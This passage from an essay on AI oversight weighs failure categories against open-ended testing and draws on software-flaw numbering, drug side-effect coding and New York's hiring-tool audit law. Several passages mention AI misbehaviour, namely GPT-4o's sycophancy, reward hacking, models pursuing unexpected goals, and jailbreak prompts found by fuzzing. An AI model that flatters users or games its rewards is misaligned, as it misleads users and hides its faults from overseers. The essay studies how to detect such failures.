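This defence is strong against the claim that lists have no place for new behaviour, but weaker against the complaint that their categories are too broad or the tests under them too narrow. NIST's list included "over-reliance" for more than a year before OpenAI announced its test, and years of work on reward hacking had mostly examined agents by themselves. The three cases may also make the lists look better than they are, because people did eventually notice and describe these behaviours, often with the help of an existing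 word. A behaviour that fitted no category would be less likely to leave a traceable record.

### Searching without a checklist

Open-ended methods are meant to find new kinds of behaviour, and they have had some success. Yu and colleagues point to work by Ethan Perez and colleagues, who had language models write new tests. Another project, LLMArena, placed several models together. Together, the two projects found models pursuing unexpected goals, faults that worsened as models grew larger, and herding among groups of models.

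Most automated searches are less open than they seem, because the tester has already decided what counts as a failure. GPTFuzz, a prompt-rewriting tool that Yu and colleagues count among the known unknowns, can find a jailbreak that no person would have thought of. But if it looks only for forbidden replies, it won't report excessive flattery, because flattery isn't forbidden.

Another method is to collect conversations and then look for groups in them. In one study that Yu and colleagues cite, prompts that shared the label "violent wrongdoing" formed distinct groups, such as planning an act and writing a role-play. Some harmless-looking prompts also drew harmful replies. A list made in advance would probably have hidden both patterns. People still have to decide which groups are dangerous and what to call them.

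A language model can help with that work, though it may overlook what people imply without saying. Yu and colleagues used one to grade chatbots' answers to teenagers with mental health problems on five qualities, such as how well the answer built trust. It gave exactly the same grade as an expert for 77% of a sample of 30. Most disagreements arose when the expert saw an unstated meaning. The sample is small, but an automated auditor with a fixed scoring sheet could well miss a new behaviour for the same reason.

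A model asked to generate examples of failures can also miss some kinds. None of the 8,356 scenarios that La Malfa and colleagues generated fell under "geopolitical and security risks", a category they created only because real incidents required it, and only eight were about manipulation by an agent. This may be partly because they asked about particular job tasks, and a newer model might produce a wider range of scenarios. Their results suggest that generated scenarios and recorded incidents can each supply categories that the other lacks.

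Human testers with no checklist sensed that something was wrong with GPT-4o in April 2025, before any of OpenAI's measurements showed it. Their finding was vague, which made it easy to overrule when the scores were good. OpenAI has since promised to block a release because of such impressions, even if it can't yet measure the problem.

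## Whether labels change what overseers do

A label improves oversight only if it leads developers, regulators, auditors, buyers or users to do something they wouldn't otherwise have done. Even if OpenAI had tested GPT-4o for sycophancy before releasing it, for example, someone at the company would still have had to act on a poor score. AI labels are too new to have much of a record, so the longest experience comes from labels for software flaws and drug side effects.

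### One number for each software flaw

In 1998 a dozen leading organisations each had a different name for the same well-known flaw in an online phone book program, according to the CVE Program's *A Progress Report on the CVE Initiative*. Companies buying security scanners couldn't compare them. A scanner said to check for 400 flaws covered about as many separate problems as another said to check for 200, according to Route Fifty's *CVE* (2009).

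Two employees of MITRE, a non-profit research company, proposed a common list of software security flaws in January 1999. The list, called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gives each flaw its own number. It opened to the public that September with 321 entries, according to the CVE Program's *History*. A buyer can now check whether two scanners look for the same flaw, and a software company can state exactly which flaw an update repairs. The scanner example is good evidence that common names make products easier to compare, but it doesn't show how much safer anyone became.

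Nobody can judge a flaw's urgency from its number alone, so many organisations also use a severity score. Przymus, Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades*, examined 6,464 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. The scores had a negligible association with how quickly developers fixed a flaw. The age of the affected version mattered much more.

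This is weaker evidence against labels than it looks. Only 58% of the flaws had a score, and a flaw often gets its CVE number after developers have written the repair, so in those cases the score could not have sped up the repair. The study also doesn't cover how quickly the companies that use Linux installed the repairs. The Linux team deliberately assigns no severity, because the same flaw may be trivial in a refrigerator and serious in a data centre. Supporters of purpose labels for AI make the same argument about face detection.

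### A shorter list with deadlines

Attackers had used fewer than 4% of known flaws, according to *BOD 22-01*, guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. In November 2021 the agency therefore started a much shorter list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which lists only flaws that have a CVE number, credible evidence of attacks and a remedy. An accompanying order gave civilian federal agencies deadlines for fixing the listed flaws.

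Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley report the agency's own results in *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*. Organisations fixed listed flaws nine days faster on average than unlisted ones, and 36 days faster if the flaw was open to the internet. The share of listed flaws that stayed exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72% in federal agencies, but by only 31% among the state and local governments and infrastructure operators that used the agency's scanning service.

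Those other organisations could read the same list, but the order didn't bind them. The gap between 72% and 31% suggests that the duty had an effect beyond the label, but doesn't prove it, because federal agencies may also have had more staff or more room for improvement. The comparison with unlisted flaws has a different weakness. Every listed flaw has a remedy, but some unlisted ones may not, so listed flaws would tend to get fixed sooner even if nobody read the list.

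The Record reports figures from the security company Bitsight that show a larger difference. The median time to fix a listed flaw was 174 days, 3.5 times faster than for unlisted flaws, which implies about 600 days for the latter. Even 174 days is slow, since attackers were using half of the exploited flaws within two days of disclosure, according to CISA's guidance. Dark Reading's *Does CISA's KEV Catalog Speed Up Remediation?* (2024) concludes that organisations were patching listed flaws faster, "but not fast enough".

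The 2021 order required agencies to report their progress but didn't penalise those that missed a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. A new directive from CISA (2026) replaced the simple rule in June. Agencies now prioritise each flaw by whether it is on the list, whether outsiders can reach the affected system, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control a successful attack would give them. The label still matters, but a flaw in a public website can now take priority over the same flaw in an internal system.

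Naming flaws also takes more work than it used to. *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that new CVE submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST, which adds details such as severity and affected products, decided in April 2026 to do this only for the most critical flaws. Under the new policy, it accepts emailed requests for a severity score on a particular flaw (NIST, 2026). A common register of AI flaws would probably need similar triage soon after it became popular.

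### Coded reports of drug side effects

Doctors' varied wording was a problem for drug regulators. One doctor reports that a patient's heart was "racing" and another writes of "fluttering in the chest". The Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), which regulators and drug companies developed together in the 1990s, lets doctors keep using ordinary language while a coder files both descriptions under "palpitations". This term belongs to "cardiac disorders", one of the broad groups at the top of a five-level hierarchy.

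Once reports have common codes, a regulator can look for side effects that come up unusually often with one drug. A standard measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

PRR = (share of the drug's reports that mention the effect) / (share of all other drugs' reports that mention it)

Suppose a regulator has 1,000 reports about a new drug, and 30 of them (3%) mention palpitations. Among 100,000 reports about other drugs, 1,000 (1%) do. The ratio is 3, which is a reason to investigate. If 20 of the 30 reports had used some other word and nobody had coded them as palpitations, the drug's share would have been 1% and the ratio 1, so the regulator would not have had that reason to investigate.

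Researchers can calculate the ratio without knowing how many people took the drug. This would be useful in AI, where outsiders rarely know how often people use a product. With common codes for products and harms, a researcher could check whether self-harm appears in an unusually large share of one chatbot's incident reports, compared with other chatbots' reports. A large share would only be a reason to look further, because a single news story can prompt many similar reports about a drug or a chatbot.

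The benefit of MedDRA itself is hard to measure because its effect also depends on the law. Drug companies must report serious side effects, and regulators can demand a new warning or take a drug off the market. Without those powers, regulators could not make a company respond to a ratio of 3. A fair test of the coding alone would give one team coded reports and another team the same reports uncoded, then compare how soon each noticed side effects that later investigations confirmed.

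### Twelve ways to report an AI flaw

AI has no comparably established numbers for flaws or codes for harm. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. The shortest form had seven fields and the longest had 53. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. Their categories differed so much that information from one form is hard to transfer to another.

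A researcher who finds a prompt that defeats the safeguards of five companies' chatbots may have to fill in five forms. The companies don't share such reports by default, so one may fix the problem while another never hears of it. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know which version of a model was involved and how the user reached it, since the same model can behave differently on a website and in a coding tool. Most forms either have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box.

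Longpre and colleagues built a common form, with six required fields, for sending one report to several organisations. They developed it with advice from 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The form could save reporters considerable work and give recipients better information. It doesn't require recipients to fix anything, so its effect on repairs will depend on what they choose to do.

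### Employers decide whether they are covered

New York City's Local Law 144 gives employers duties based on an AI label, and researchers have studied the law's effects. Since July 2023, employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor compare the tool's results by sex and race every year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

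Software counts as such a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore buy the same software and have different duties. The employer decides whether its use meets the definition, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision.

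For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for the required documents as if they were applying for jobs. In October and November 2023, the students checked 391 employers and spent up to 30 minutes on each.

| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
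| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The low numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such software, some may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition, and others may have sent notices only to applicants. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that fail to. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The sample also leaned towards firms that hire Cornell University graduates, so employers of warehouse or restaurant staff may behave differently.

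The label did change at least one employer's conduct. The company told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs to comply, but still used them elsewhere. The study doesn't show whether the people who took over the decisions were any fairer than the tools.

### An audit that nobody has to pass

The main figure in a New York audit is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, though it might be sued under others.

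Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8. This may be because hiring software is fairer than its critics think, but employers also have good reason to withhold bad results. A discrimination case can cost more than the maximum fine of $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

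Missing data can also make a result look better than it is. Suppose another 20 people applied for the job in the example without stating their sex, and all were women whom the software rejected. The women's true selection rate would be 40 out of 120, and their ratio would be 0.67 instead of 0.8. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found that such gaps could often hide a ratio below 0.8.

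Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024, and found 116 audits in 44 reports. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500. The city had no central collection, and some employers replaced last year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so a regulator who wanted to know whether a tool had become fairer would have needed to save the old copy. The researchers recommend a central archive and a standard format, which would solve this problem but wouldn't produce audits from employers who consider themselves exempt.

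### The city's one problem and the state's seventeen

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. The comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% of those calls never reached the department. Relying on complaints also works poorly when applicants can't tell whether a tool is in use.

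The department had also reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. Some of the 17 might not stand up to a legal challenge, but borderline cases alone can't explain so large a gap. The department hadn't used its official workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office. The standard form was of little use here because the people reading it weren't following a consistent procedure.

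According to DLA Piper, the department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. The recommendations include training staff, sending complaints to the right office and, where appropriate, asking employers to demonstrate their tools. A demonstration could help with the problem of definition, because an inspector could watch how much weight a recruiter gives the software's score.

### Choosing the label and having to act on it

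New York's law failed in two separate ways. The employers it was meant to oversee could choose not to apply the label, and nobody had to respond when a published audit showed a bad result.

| Label | Who applies it at first | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| Known exploited software flaw | CISA, the overseer | Federal agencies must fix the flaw |
| New York hiring tool | The employer | An annual audit, a published summary and a notice, whatever the result |
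| "High-impact" use of AI by a US federal agency | The agency | Safeguards, or an end to the use, unless an official grants a waiver |
| Critical safety incident in California | The developer | A report to the state |
| Limitation in a model card | The developer | Usually nothing |

Organisations that label themselves can overuse a label as well as underuse it. In 2024 the Linux project gained the right to assign its own CVE numbers, and it began issuing about ten times as many as others had issued for it before. Its engineers regard a CVE number as a hint that a fix may be relevant, and assigning one is little burden to the project. A New York employer that labels its software a hiring tool, however, has to pay for an audit and may be sued. So whether an organisation overuses or underuses a label probably depends on how much of a burden the label places on it.

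*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* notes that few reporting systems manage both to learn from failures and to punish those responsible, because the threat of a fine discourages people from reporting. American aviation has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers, alongside the rules that regulators enforce. An AI regulator could similarly accept confidential reports of near misses and reserve penalties for companies that conceal serious harm.

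The federal "high-impact" label avoids one of New York's failures. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which sets rules for federal agencies, told them to apply the label when an AI output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems, assess their impact and keep them under human oversight, or stop using them. But the words "principal basis" give an agency much the same discretion as New York's rules give an employer. If an official says that a benefits tool only informs the caseworker's decision, these duties may not apply.

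Agencies also publish inventories of their AI uses, so anyone can count the uses that are labelled, but not those that should have been and weren't. To estimate that number, an outside reviewer would have to draw a random sample of *unlabelled* uses, interview the staff who rely on them and apply the definition again. The same check would suit New York City, which relies on its own agencies to report their AI tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual report listed a record number of tools, which could reflect better reporting, more tools or both.

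### Incident reports that outsiders can't see

Laws on AI incidents give someone a duty to act, but there is little public record so far of how they have worked. In the EU, the reporting duty for high-risk systems can't have much effect until the rules for those systems apply in December 2027. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025, but their reports go to the Commission's AI Office, which doesn't have to publish them.

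California has required developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026. Their reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to produce its first anonymised summary until 2027. The lack of a public case in the first year is therefore poor evidence either that nothing happened or that companies are ignoring the law. The summary will count only the events that developers recognised as critical safety incidents. To learn what the label changed, the state would also have to record what its officials did after each report.

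Anyone can read public incident databases, but no official has to. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* expresses doubt that they can hold companies to account beyond making the public more aware of harm. In a study of 300 records, Popchanovska and colleagues found that courts and police do respond to many of the incidents in these databases. But a court that hears a victim's lawsuit is responding to the victim, and an editor may not add the category until later, so those records can't show that a regulator acted because of a label. Better evidence would be an inspection that began with a search for one category, or an order that cited a field in a model card.

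### Readers of model cards

A model card's warning that a model is unsuitable for hiring doesn't by itself oblige a company to avoid that use. Chae and colleagues argue that cards inform people but don't set limits or assign responsibility. A developer can add a usage policy, but American courts have been sceptical of terms that a user could reach only through a link and may never have seen. The model's licence may also contradict the policy. About 61% of the 500 popular models in Chae and colleagues' study have permissive open-source licences, which generally let people use a model for anything.

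Cards could still help readers who want to choose well. The experiment that added detailed cards to popular models measured only downloads. The New York students are a closer comparison because they wanted specific information on behalf of a job applicant. They clicked through an average of 17 pages in search of a notice and 19 in search of an audit, often without success. Only 31% of the documents they thought might be audits actually were. Wright and colleagues judged that none of the published audits explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

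Disclosure can even backfire. Wright and colleagues cite research in which equal opportunity statements reduced applications from the minority job seekers they were meant to encourage. A prominent notice about an AI hiring tool might similarly put off applicants whom the tool would have treated fairly.

The New York study didn't measure whether people made better decisions either, though that would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could ask people who buy software for universities to choose between three exam-monitoring programs, one of which loses darker-skinned students' faces much less often than the others. Half of the buyers, chosen at random, would get the vendors' ordinary brochures, and the other half would get the same facts on a standard card. The main result would be the share of each group that picked the best program. If 50% of the brochure group would pick it, the researchers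 would need about 390 buyers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60% in the card group.

A study of regulators would have to separate the effect of a label from the effect of a duty to act on it. Inspectors could receive case files with known faults, with one group's files on a standard form and the other's in the vendor's own words. Within each group, a random half would have to order a correction or explain in writing why none was needed. Researchers could compare how many faults the inspectors found and how many corrections they ordered. If the form helped inspectors find faults but only the written duty led to more corrections, better categories alone would do little to help the student in front of the webcam.
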